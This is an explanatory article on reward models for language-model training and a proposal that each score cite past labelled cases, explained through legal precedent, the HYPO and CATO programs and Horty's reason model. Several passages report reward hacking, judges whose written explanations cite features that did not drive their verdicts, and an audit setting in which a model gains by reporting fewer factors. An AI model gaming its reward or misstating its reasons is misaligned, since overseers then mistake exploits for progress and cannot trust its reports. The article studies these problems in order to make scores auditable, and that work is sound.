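# Reward models that justify their scores by citing past cases

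## Background: how outputs are scored and how courts use past cases

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another AI system so that training can favour the better ones. Developers of language models use reward models because people cannot read and grade all the outputs a training run produces. They collect human judgments on a sample, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and use it to grade the rest. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

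In a training step, the language model receives a prompt and generates one or more answers. The reward model reads each answer together with its prompt and returns a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers once a system is running. The reward model's scores therefore help explain why a system answers as it does, but there is usually no checkable record of why it gave those scores. One proposal, borrowed from law, is for each score to cite past labelled cases, much as a court's judgment cites earlier judgments.

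### From preference labels to a number

Reward models learn from preference labels. A preference label is a recorded verdict, by a person or an AI, that one output is better than another or is acceptable. Most labels are comparisons, whereas training needs numbers, and the usual bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats every answer as having a hidden strength and every label as a noisy sign of which strength is greater. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, gives a version with scores s(A) and s(B) for two answers to the same prompt:

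P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and eight prefer A. The formula returns 0.8 when the gap between the scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit these labels, and so do 11.39 and 10. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score can be interpreted only relative to another score.

Training reaches that gap by minimising the total penalty over all the labels. The penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. At a gap of 1.39, each of the eight majority labels adds 0.22 to the total and each of the two dissenting labels adds 1.61. A larger or smaller gap would raise the total. A real reward model is trained this way on a large collection of pairs at once. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns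 its internal state at the end of the text into one number. What it learns from the labelled pairs lets it score answers that nobody has compared.

Neither the labels nor the score records the annotators' reasons. Some of the eight who preferred A may have liked its accuracy and others its tone, while the two dissenters may have spotted an error. The labels show only eight votes against two, and the score shows only a gap of 1.39. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, says that a reward "hides how it was earned". Its example is a reward of 0.42, which doesn't show that the failures were ungrounded guesses about obscure subjects. Worse, the score rises when the system in training exploits a flaw in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking, so an overseer who watches only the score will mistake the exploit for progress.

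### Judge models and their written reasons

A judge model is a language model that reads an output and writes a verdict, often with reasons. Lambert reproduces a standard prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, give a short explanation, and end with the letter of the better answer. A judge model can serve as a reward model, but its verdict must be converted to a number for training. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one conversion, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the final letter. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11, and a probability of 0.6 gives about −0.51.

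Lambert notes that such judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on benchmarks, but this is no longer reliably true. *Think Twice* (2025) finds that judges trained to reason at length overtake both number-only models and simpler judges once they exceed 14 billion parameters, although a number-only model still had the top score on one well-known benchmark. Developers can therefore have written reasons without giving up accuracy, but this doesn't establish that those reasons provide an audit trail.

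A model may reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred answer B for four reasons, including that A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it praised the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and it matched none of the expert's reasons. The larger o3 matched three. Across a wider set of comparisons, the best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

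Poor reasons can do damage in training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict but give a justification that misses the decisive point. On one set of expert preferences, this happened in 5.6 per cent of correct verdicts for Gemini 3 Pro and 59.0 per cent for RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with the other judges in between. (Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and marked the answers, so its own figure is probably too low.) They then used RRM-32B and a general model, Qwen3-14B, to train the same language model. The two judges were almost equally accurate, at 74.7 and 74.1 per cent, but Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons less often, in 40.0 per cent of its correct verdicts. Rewards rose in both runs, but the language model kept improving under Qwen3-14B, while its performance collapsed under RRM-32B. One pair of judges cannot establish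 that the reasons made the difference, but the judges' accuracy did not predict the result here.

An auditor can spot a bad reason when a judge states it openly, such as crediting an answer for its bullet points. It is harder to spot a reason that reads well but played no part in the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by attaching false labels to pairs of answers, for instance that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapping the labels while leaving the answers unchanged. On creative writing, the swap changed the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku picked the first answer by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o's rate changed by 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Two of the six judges often mentioned the dates on factual questions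 but almost never on creative writing. All six are old models, and the size of the effect may well have changed. The experimenters found the influence only because they had planted the labels themselves. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls such explanations rationalised, meaning that they persuade human readers while citing features that did not cause the decision.

In some designs, the reward does not come from the written evaluation. The judge in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a score from 0 to 10. A separate layer computes the reward from the judge's internal state just before each written score, so the system in training learns from a different number than the one a reader sees.

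### Following, distinguishing and overruling

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws a close parallel between AI models and judges, with training data in the role of precedent. A precedent is a past decided case used to decide or justify a decision in a new one. The difference that matters to an auditor is that a judge in a common-law country such as England or the United States names the earlier cases and argues about them in a published text, while a reward model computes its score from all its labels together, without citing any.

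Two English cases show how the argument works. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), a husband working in Ceylon promised £30 a month to his wife, who was staying in England on medical advice. The marriage later failed and she sued for the money. She lost because the court presumed that spouses do not intend domestic arrangements to be legally enforceable. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), a husband who had left his wife signed a promise to transfer their house to her if she paid off the mortgage. She paid it off, but he refused to transfer the house, and his lawyer relied on *Balfour*.

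The court could have followed *Balfour* by treating the new case as the same in the respects that matter and deciding it the same way. Instead, it distinguished *Balfour* because, according to e-lawresources' *Merritt v Merritt*, the Merritts had separated, and separated spouses generally do intend to hold each other to their agreements. *Balfour* stayed in force for couples who are still together. Overruling *Balfour* would have meant declaring that it no longer counted. Courts have much less freedom to overrule than to distinguish. The Court of Appeal, which decided both cases, ordinarily cannot overrule its own decisions but may always distinguish them. Even a court with the power to overrule needs more than a preference for a different result, although the US Supreme Court's majority in *Dobbs* (2022) described adherence to precedent as "not an inexorable command".

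Two cases always differ in something, but a court cannot distinguish them by pointing to just any difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* sets out the rules. The later court must keep the conditions of the earlier ruling and add to them, and its narrower ruling must still produce the same result in the earlier case. On one account of precedent, the court also cannot rely on a fact that was present in the earlier case, since that would imply that the earlier court got the balance wrong.

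A case has an outcome, which is the side that won, and a ruling, or *ratio decidendi*, which is the proposition of law that settled the dispute. Later courts work out the ruling from the judgment as a whole. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that held a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could be about drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure its user, and only the court's reasoning helps to choose between these. A bare preference label records which output won without giving a ruling that explains why.

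Past cases can also differ in how strongly they constrain later decisions. A court must follow a binding precedent when it applies, even if the court thinks the precedent is wrong. An advisory precedent is only something to consider, much as people use their own past choices as a guide to what is probably right but feel free to change their minds.

### A score that cites precedents

Under the proposal, a reward model would likewise provide a short record of the precedents behind every score. It would draw them from a case base, a stored collection of past cases with their outcomes and any recorded reasons. The table gives an invented example in which a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the answer states that landlords must return deposits within 30 days.

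| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Not acceptable; score 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Cases cited | No. 212, a question about inheritance (not acceptable); No. 340, a question about dismissal from a job (not acceptable) |
| Shared features | The law differs between countries; the user named no country; the answer states one rule as certain |
| Contrary case | No. 87, a question about a rental deposit (acceptable), where the answer also states one rule as certain |
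| Why it does not apply | The user in No. 87 had named the country |

No. 87 is the closest of the three cases in subject, and a search for similar texts might well rank it first. The record's reason for setting it aside depends on whether that user named a country, which a reader can check by opening the file. Legal theorists and computer scientists have defined such features precisely, calling them factors and dimensions. The cited cases support the verdict "not acceptable", but they give no reason to prefer a score of 0.2 to one of 0.3, and such differences affect training.

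Besides the table, an auditor would need to inspect the stored cases, their labels and where those labels came from, because a citation can accurately report an entry that is itself false. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave a language model a borderline refund request for a computer game and three near-copies of it. When the near-copies were marked as denied, the model approved the request in none of six tries. When they were marked as approved, it approved the request in all six, and in one quoted decision it gave "similar past cases" as part of its reason. The cases did sway the decision, but their recorded outcomes were the opposite of what the person who wrote them had judged correct.

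Omissions are harder to detect than errors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses auditors who check mainly the factors that a model reports as important. In its hiring example, a model maximises its expected payoff by reporting no factors, because reporting one makes a check more likely. Similarly, if an auditor looked up only the cited cases, a reward model would benefit from citing few, so the audit has to search the whole case base for contrary cases that the record omits. A correct record may also mention only one of several problems. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of denied requests, points out that when a request fails on two independent grounds, fixing only the one mentioned in the explanation does not change the outcome. Likewise, if the 30-day deadline in the deposit answer is also false, asking for the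 user's country will not be enough to correct the answer.

Another question is whether the record explains the score. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditable decisions by AI agents, proposes two conditions: an outside judge can reconstruct the verdict from the record alone, and the verdict changes when someone removes the evidence. Testing the second condition requires experiments on the reward model itself to find out whether its citations are faithful, meaning that the cited cases influenced the score in the way the justification claims. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging every output in full, with each component of its reward, so that people can investigate new questions about old training runs.

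Supporters of precedent-citing scores can claim three benefits. The first is contestation, which means challenging a decision in a way that can get it reconsidered and changed. Somebody who objects to the score of 0.2 could argue that No. 87 is the better match or that the label on No. 212 was a mistake. With only a number, they would have no reasoning to dispute. The second is oversight, because auditors could sample scores and check the citations against the files without reconstructing the reward model's workings from its numbers. The third is the detection of value drift, a change over time in the standards a reward model applies that nobody decided on. If the reward model distinguished No. 87 in March because the user in that case had named a country, then followed it in September for users who had not, comparing the two records would show which standard had changed.

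## Arguing from past cases: the programs HYPO and CATO

When one side in a dispute cites a helpful precedent, the other side can usually point out a difference between the precedent and the current case, or cite a precedent of its own. Some researchers in artificial intelligence and law therefore treat a citation as the start of an argument. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, call reasoning from cases "inherently adversarial" and present HYPO, a program that drafts arguments for both sides.

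HYPO covers US trade secret disputes, in which a company (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor (the defendant) misused its confidential information. The law has no exact definition of a trade secret, so lawyers rely heavily on past cases. A lawyer enters the facts of a new dispute, and HYPO returns outline arguments with citations. Its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students, added information about why a similarity or difference between cases matters.

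The record for the deposit answer in the previous section is already structured like such an argument, with No. 87 as the other side's counterexample.

### How HYPO describes and ranks cases

HYPO describes each case by dimensions, which are features that come in degrees and favour one outcome more as they rise or fall. Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, lists 13 of them, including the number of outsiders who learned the secret, the security measures the plaintiff took, and the time and money the defendant saved. Each dimension has prerequisites (facts that must hold for it to apply) and a scale with a direction. For disclosures to outsiders, the scale runs from 0 to 10 million people, and the plaintiff's position weakens as the number rises.

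HYPO checks the new case against all 13 dimensions and records which ones apply and which are near misses. A dimension is a near miss when the case lacks only the fact that would place it on that dimension's scale. HYPO then retrieves the stored cases that share at least one applicable dimension with the new case and ranks them by how "on point" they are.

The ranking compares sets of shared dimensions, not totals. Let N be the set of dimensions that apply to the new case, and let A and B be the sets that apply to two precedents. The first precedent is more on point than the second when

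(B ∩ N) ⊂ (A ∩ N)

HYPO ranks one precedent above another if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. Suppose that disclosures, security measures and bribery all matter in the new case. A precedent that shares disclosures and security measures outranks one that shares only disclosures. It does not outrank one that shares only bribery, even though it shares more dimensions, because bribery is not among them. HYPO keeps both because each offers a different way to argue the case. Dimensions that apply to the precedent but not to the new case do not affect its rank, but they can be used later to distinguish the two cases.

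### One dispute in three moves

*Crown Industries v. Kawneer* (1971) shows the program at work. Crown developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers. It sold the packs to shops, where people could inspect them, and described them to Kawneer while negotiating a contract. Nobody promised to keep the information confidential. When Kawneer brought out a competing product, Crown sued.

Ashley entered these facts and recorded that seven outsiders had learned the secret. The two dimensions that applied were disclosure to outsiders and disclosure to the defendant in negotiations. One of the five near misses was whether the outsiders had agreed to confidentiality. HYPO found precedents for Kawneer on both dimensions, and one of its arguments was as follows.

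1. **Kawneer's point.** Crown disclosed its product information to outsiders. In *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* (1970), the plaintiff had done the same and lost, so Crown should lose too.
2. **Crown's response.** *Midland-Ross* is different because that plaintiff told 100 outsiders and Crown told only seven. There is also a counterexample. In *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls* (1975), the plaintiff won even though 6,000 outsiders had received its drawings.
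3. **Kawneer's rebuttal.** *Data General* is different because the outsiders in that case were under an obligation of confidentiality, and Crown's were not. Crown had also disclosed its information to Kawneer directly in negotiations, which had not happened in *Data General*.

HYPO then suggested a hypothetical change to the facts that would help Crown. The program is named for such hypotheticals. If the seven outsiders had agreed to confidentiality, *Data General* would share both that dimension and disclosure to outsiders with the new case. It would then be more on point than *Midland-Ross*, and Crown could use it to "trump" Kawneer's citation. When Ashley ran the program again with this change, it produced no rebuttal for Kawneer.

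HYPO also compares the strength of the two sides, but only roughly. A side has the stronger argument if it can cite at least one case that the other side cannot trump and the other side has no such case. The number of untrumped cases makes no difference. On the real facts only Kawneer had any, while on the altered facts both sides did. The court in fact ruled for Kawneer and relied on *Midland-Ross*. (Crown's lawyers could not have cited *Data General*, which came four years later.)

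This comparison is too coarse to justify an exact score, but it identifies a fact that would change the balance and the precedent that makes that fact important. It also identifies disputes in which both sides have an untrumped case, and a developer could send those disputes to a person.

### What CATO added

CATO replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a feature of a case that counts towards one particular outcome, and in CATO it is either present or absent. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines CATO's factors more narrowly, as stereotypical fact patterns that favour one side and that other considerations can defeat. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, bribing an employee favours the plaintiff, and disclosing secrets to outsiders favours the defendant.

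Factors are easier to use than dimensions, but they discard information. Bench-Capon explains that a few disclosures may count for neither side, a larger number produces the factor "secrets disclosed to outsiders", and an extreme number produces a stronger factor for information in the public domain. If *Crown* and *Midland-Ross* both received the middle label, Crown could no longer distinguish the precedent by comparing seven outsiders with 100, because the person who set the thresholds would already have decided to treat those numbers alike.

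CATO also added a hierarchy that links each factor to broader legal concerns. The top level contains the two things a plaintiff must establish, that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The first depends on whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff kept it secret. The second can rest on a breach of confidence or on improper means such as bribery. The 26 factors are at the bottom level and serve as evidence for or against these concerns.

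The hierarchy helps a side argue about whether a difference matters. Bench-Capon illustrates this with three simplified cases.

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff | Security measures; deception by the defendant | Disclosure to outsiders; information available elsewhere |
| *NoMeasures* | Defendant | Bribery by the defendant | Disclosure to outsiders; information available elsewhere |
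| *Bribed* | Undecided | Security measures; bribery by the defendant | Disclosure to outsiders; information open to reverse engineering |

Suppose the plaintiff in *Bribed* cites *Deceived*. The defendant can distinguish it by pointing out that nobody in *Bribed* used deception. The plaintiff can then downplay the distinction by arguing that bribery and deception are both improper means, so one can substitute for the other. The defendant can also point out that competitors could have reverse-engineered the product in *Bribed*. The plaintiff can answer that the information in *Deceived* was available elsewhere, which is much the same weakness. Without the hierarchy, a program might answer the point about reverse engineering by citing the bribe, which has no bearing on how easily others could work out the secret.

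A side can emphasise a distinction in the same way. If the defendant cites *NoMeasures*, the plaintiff can reply that the company in that case took no security measures. This difference matters because the hierarchy connects it to secrecy, which every plaintiff must establish. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), CATO adjusts how abstractly it describes a difference to suit the comparison and blocks interpretations that other factors strongly contradict.

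Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, report a controlled experiment in which CATO taught basic argument skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. CATO also took the students' tests, and the graders didn't know which answers were the program's. AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* reports that CATO was among the best in the class on the argument test but below average at writing legal memos.

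The same flexibility is a problem for an auditor. CATO can interpret a pair of cases differently depending on which side it is arguing for, so a reward model with this ability could easily rationalise a verdict it had already reached.

### How much a precedent should weigh

The simplest measure of weight is overlap, meaning how much the precedent shares with the new case. In the table, overlap alone can't decide *Bribed*, because *Deceived* and *NoMeasures* each share two factors with it but point to opposite outcomes. Even a larger case base may not contain a perfect match, since 26 factors allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. A lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent can therefore nearly always find some difference.

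GREBE, a program that Karl Branting developed for workers' compensation claims, compares the structure of cases. Blass and Forbus, in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, explain that it uses a version of structure mapping, a theory of how people draw analogies. GREBE represents facts as relations, such as "Fred assaulted Rick by punching him", and searches for the best way to pair the people and events in one case with those in another. It then applies the result of the precedent whose pairing covers the most of both cases. This method keeps track of who did what to whom, which a list of features can lose. In a blind test, an expert's grades for GREBE's analyses compared favourably with those for law students' analyses.

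Structural similarity can still mislead. Blass and Forbus compare precedents and keep only the facts that recur, which in their experiments meant facts with a probability of at least 0.6 within a group of similar cases. They expect irrelevant details to drop out because legal cases vary so much, but they acknowledge that one can survive if it is common enough, much as a program might learn from examples that dinner always takes place in the evening. If most accepted answers in a reward model's case base happened to use bullet points, the bullet points could survive too.

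Another approach compares cases one issue at a time. Bench-Capon's example is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had taken security measures, but other people could easily duplicate the recipe. The court held that ease of duplication did not by itself prevent the recipe from being a trade secret. This helps the plaintiff in *Bribed*, who also took security measures to protect information that others could work out. In a comparison of whole cases, the defendant could distinguish *Mason* because it involved a breach of confidence instead of a bribe. That difference is irrelevant if the only issue is whether the information was valuable enough to protect.

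Dividing cases into issues also makes the number of combinations manageable. In Bench-Capon's scheme, no issue depends on more than five elements, so each has at most 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle them all. This assumes that someone has identified the right issues and that each element is clearly present or absent. But Bench-Capon points out that the legal text behind CATO refers to the "extent" of secrecy and the "amount" of effort, which are matters of degree.

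Overlap, structure and issues don't explain why one consideration should outweigh another. Some researchers look for the explanation in the values that decisions serve. Rissland and colleagues describe an approach by Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor that treats past cases as evidence of how courts rank competing values, and decides new cases as consistently with that ranking as possible. *Mason*, for instance, might show that courts care more about protecting a company that guards its information than about leaving competitors free to use what they could have discovered. A precedent could then matter in a case with different facts if the same values were in conflict. But a single outcome may be consistent with several rankings, so a reader needs the court's reasons to choose between them.

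#### Why the rationale matters

Ashley and Rissland describe a precedent as a decision that a court made because of some features and in spite of others. Anyone who wants to apply it elsewhere has to know which features supported the decision and which weighed against it. HYPO stores the facts and the winner but not the court's rationale, which can affect how much a precedent helps, as in *Data General*. Ashley considers two readings of that case. If the plaintiff won after 6,000 disclosures because courts do not insist on much secrecy, the case would help Crown a great deal. If the plaintiff won because confidentiality restrictions had preserved the secrecy, the case would help Crown very little, since Crown had imposed none. According to Ashley's summary of the judgment, the court relied on the restrictions.

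A rationale can also make a precedent more useful. The product in *Mason* was unique, unlike the one in *Bribed*, so a defendant could argue that uniqueness explained the result in *Mason*. Bench-Capon replies that the relevant part of the judgment does not mention uniqueness. If only the court's stated reasons count, as in the reason model of precedent, *Mason* still supports the plaintiff in *Bribed*.

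The rationale for a past decision has to be convincing as well as known. When a precedent is only advisory, its analogical weight (how strongly it supports the same result in a similar case) comes mainly from its rationale. Suppose an annotator accepted an answer because they overlooked a false legal deadline in it. A new answer with the same false deadline would closely resemble the old one, but the resemblance would be no reason to accept it.

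A verdict can be useful even without an explanation. If many annotators independently reject similar answers, they have probably noticed something real, and reward models already learn from such patterns. But a pattern across hundreds of labels gives an auditor little reason to trust any one of them as a precedent. The need to treat like cases alike gives courts another reason to follow a poorly explained decision, but this reason is stronger where precedents are binding.

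### How often the programs agreed with courts

Ashley compared HYPO's output with the judgments in four real cases. In two, *Crown* and *USM v. Marson*, the program produced the stronger argument for the side that won. In *Amoco v. Lindley*, its stronger argument was for the plaintiff, but the court ruled for the defendant. In *Structural Dynamics v. Engineering Mechanics*, its output matched the court's decision about a breach of a confidentiality agreement but included strong arguments for both sides of the trade secrets claim. Four cases are far too few for a meaningful accuracy rate, and predicting winners was not HYPO's main purpose.

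HYPO's result in *Amoco* differed from the court's even though the program had found the decisive point. Both distinguished the same precedent because its confidentiality agreement was more specific than Amoco's. The court gave that difference more weight than HYPO, which treats a distinction as less serious than a counterexample that is more on point. A record can therefore cite the right case and the right difference and still support the wrong verdict.

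HYPO did better at finding relevant precedents. In *USM*, it chose nine cases as the best for the plaintiff, and the court had cited seven of them in the plaintiff's favour. It also marked as important nine of the ten cases in its case base that the court had discussed. It missed another 31 that the court discussed because they were not in the case base.

Prediction became an explicit goal in later work. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) notes that CATO leaves its user to decide which side the balance of factors favours, whereas a later program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), predicts the outcome. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley designed IBP to work in stages:

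- It divides the dispute into issues and forms a hypothesis about who should win each one.
- It tests each hypothesis by trying to explain away the precedents that contradict it.
- It combines the results using logical rules about what a plaintiff must establish.

IBP drew on more than 180 cases, while Ashley's list for HYPO had 33, two of them invented. IBP's design suggests how an argument could lead to a verdict with its steps visible, since a reader can see which issue decided the case. But Bench-Capon warns that any collection of precedents is likely to contain biased or mistaken decisions, and a program that closely matches past outcomes can reproduce those faults. He also warns that predictions based on old cases become less reliable as the law changes.

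### What the programs took for granted

HYPO, CATO and IBP started from cases that people had already analysed. For HYPO, a lawyer read and summarised each judgment, and someone then entered the parties, products, disclosures and agreements by hand. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) says that such systems needed "extensive manual knowledge engineering". Blass and Forbus add that research with factors has relied on people to list the factors, although software can then help find them in the text of a case.

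Drawing up the list of factors requires legal judgment. CATO has one factor for information that a competitor could obtain by reverse engineering and another for information that the defendant actually obtained that way. A coder who confused the two would misstate what the defendant did. The hierarchy depends on similar choices, and according to AcaWiki's summary, the CATO paper it reviews does not explain how the designers made them. If they had placed bribery and deception under different concerns, the plaintiff in *Bribed* would not have had the best answer to the defendant's distinction.

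Even simple facts about a case can vary between accounts of it. Ashley and Rissland give the number of outsiders in *Crown* as five in their text and seven in their sample argument. They give the number in *Midland-Ross* as 100, while the list of cases in Ashley's dissertation has 150. These discrepancies do not affect the argument in *Crown*, because *Crown* has fewer outsiders than *Midland-Ross* either way. But HYPO compares whatever numbers its users enter, and only someone who checked the judgments could tell which were right.

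## The view that past cases should bind the score

HYPO and CATO draft arguments for both sides and leave a person to pick the winner. That suits a law student, but a citation meant to justify a score has to do more. In the deposit example, the reward model rejected the answer, cited Nos. 212 and 340, and distinguished No. 87. If past cases are only advisory, it could instead have accepted the answer, cited No. 87, and distinguished the other two because they had nothing to do with housing. Both records would describe the cases correctly, and an auditor could not call either verdict a mistake.

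Supporters of binding precedent conclude that a citation constrains a score only if some verdicts would contradict past cases. A reward model would sometimes have to give a score that its training alone would not have produced, just as judges must sometimes "follow decisions they do not agree with", in words that Caputo quotes. An auditor with the case base and a description of the new output could work out which verdicts were permissible and check whether the actual verdict was one of them. The auditor would not need access to the reward model's internal state, and could find a wrong verdict even when the written reasons read well.

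Making past cases binding also preserves their mistakes. If an annotator wrongly accepted No. 87, the reward model must keep accepting similar answers until somebody overrules that decision. Supporters can reply that a reward model isn't following precedent if it can ignore any past case it would have scored differently.

All of this depends on what "answers like it" means. The philosopher John Horty has given two exact definitions, the result model and the reason model, which use factors like those in CATO.

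### What it takes to force a verdict

On the result model, a new case must get the same outcome as a past case if it is at least as strong for that outcome, which is a fortiori reasoning. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* sets out two conditions for this. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winning outcome in the precedent, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

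Let W be the factors for the winning outcome in the precedent and L the factors against it. Let F and G be the factors for and against that same outcome in the new case. The precedent forces the outcome when

W ⊆ F and G ⊆ L

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The court's reasons do not appear in this test. Only the facts and the result count.

The reason model adds the court's stated reason, R, which consists of some or all of the factors in W. By treating R as enough to win, the court ranked it above all the factors in L, so any set of factors that includes all of R outranks any set drawn from L. A case base is inconsistent if one decision ranks a set X above a set Y while another ranks Y above X. A later court may decide a case for a given reason only if adding that decision keeps the case base consistent. If no reason for one outcome passes this test,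 the court must choose the other.

Prakken proves that, when the case base is consistent to begin with, all this reduces to a test almost identical to the first:

R ⊆ F and G ⊆ L

Since R never contains more than W, the reason model forces every outcome that the result model forces, and often others as well. The two models coincide when courts cite every factor on the winning side as their reason. (Case bases that already contain contradictions need separate treatment.)

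Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the example of an airline that refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, but the court found for the airline because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. A later passenger wants to board with a dog that is also restrained and also a risk, but is an assistance animal. The second court cannot use the restraint to justify ruling for this passenger, since the first court ranked the risk above it. The second court may still rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor the first court never had to weigh.

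Rigoni (2014) defends Horty's account, the reason model, against some legal theorists who hold that precedents are rules. On this model, the second court in Mullins's example leaves the first ruling unchanged and adds a new ranking alongside it.

### Three responses and one precedent

Suppose a case base contains one past response. It answered the user's question and stated its uncertainty, but it was too long and needlessly referred the user to a professional. A reviewer accepted it because it answered the question. The reviewer must now decide whether to accept responses A, B and C.

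| Response | Factors for acceptance | Factors for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent (accepted because it answers) | Answers; states uncertainty | Overlong; needless referral |
| A | Answers | Overlong |
| B | Answers; states uncertainty | Overlong; false fact |
| C | Answers | Needless referral; false fact |

The result model leaves open whether to accept response A. It would require acceptance only if A had both of the precedent's merits, and A lacks one because it does not state its uncertainty. A also has one fault fewer than the precedent, but under the result model a missing fault cannot make up for a missing merit.

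Under the reason model, the reviewer must accept A. In the precedent, the reviewer ranked {answers} above {overlong} and {needless referral}, both separately and together. A's only fault is its length, so length is the only reason the reviewer could give for rejecting it. But that would rank {overlong} above {answers}, which reverses the earlier ranking.

Response B contains a false fact, which the precedent did not, so neither model requires the reviewer to accept it. The models differ on which reasons the reviewer may give for rejecting it. The result model ignores reasons, so it allows a rejection for length. The reason model does not allow a rejection for length alone, because that would rank {overlong} above every combination of B's merits, including {answers} on its own, which contradicts the precedent. It does allow a rejection for the false fact, because the reviewer has never weighed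 a false fact against anything. Accepting B would also be consistent with the precedent.

Suppose the reviewer rejects B for the false fact. This decision ranks {false fact} above {answers}, above {states uncertainty}, and above the two together.

Under the reason model, response C must now be rejected. The only reason to accept C is that it answers the question. Accepting it for that reason would rank {answers} above all of C's faults, including {false fact}, but the decision on B ranked {false fact} above {answers}. The needless referral does not affect this argument. Under the result model, C can still be accepted or rejected, because B was overlong and C is not, which makes the case for rejecting C weaker in one respect.

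The verdict on C depends on how the reviewer worded the reason for rejecting B. If the reason had been "overlong and contains a false fact", the decision would have ranked only that combination above B's merits. C is not overlong, so the reviewer could have accepted it. The order of decisions matters too. If the reviewer had accepted B because it answers, {answers} would outrank {false fact}. The reviewer could still have rejected C, but only by citing the referral and the false fact together, since the earlier decisions would have ruled out each of them alone. Whoever decides the first case of a new kind therefore has a good deal of influence over later ones. A developer might want its most careful reviewers to decide those first cases.

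*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes an even stricter rule, the "strict model", in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. The original reviewer accepted a response because it answered the question, and A, B and C all answer the question. The strict model would therefore require accepting all three, despite the false facts. The reason model avoids this because the reviewer ranked answering the question above only the faults present in the precedent.

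### From verdicts to rewards

Horty developed his models for courts, but other researchers have seen a use for them in AI. In the thesis *Towards a generalized Reason model*, Thoelke (2024) considers how AI systems could acquire norms. People can write the norms by hand in a logical language, or a system can learn them from data. Thoelke finds that each approach lacks some desirable property, such as scalability or transparency, and proposes the reason model as a suitable framework for combining the two approaches.

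To use the reason model with preference labels, a developer must first turn each comparison into a case, with the two outputs in place of the two parties to a lawsuit. Suppose the first output states its uncertainty, the second does not, and the second is shorter. Stating uncertainty is then a factor that favours the first output, and being shorter is a factor that favours the second. Features that the outputs share favour neither. If an annotator prefers the first output because it states its uncertainty, the case ranks {states uncertainty} above {shorter}. The reward model must then prefer the output that states its uncertainty whenever another pair differs in just these two ways.

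Trade secret cases have a fixed plaintiff and defendant, but the order of two outputs in a comparison is arbitrary. The developer can therefore enter every comparison twice, swapping the outputs the second time. Otherwise a precedent about the first output would not apply to an identical output that came second.

#### Why precedents give an ordering

A precedent of this kind determines which output must score higher, but not by how much. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 between the scores gives the preferred output a 52% chance of winning a comparison, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Either gap would satisfy the precedent. The verdicts on A, B and C don't determine exact scores either. The forced rejection of C only requires its score to fall below the developer's threshold for acceptance.

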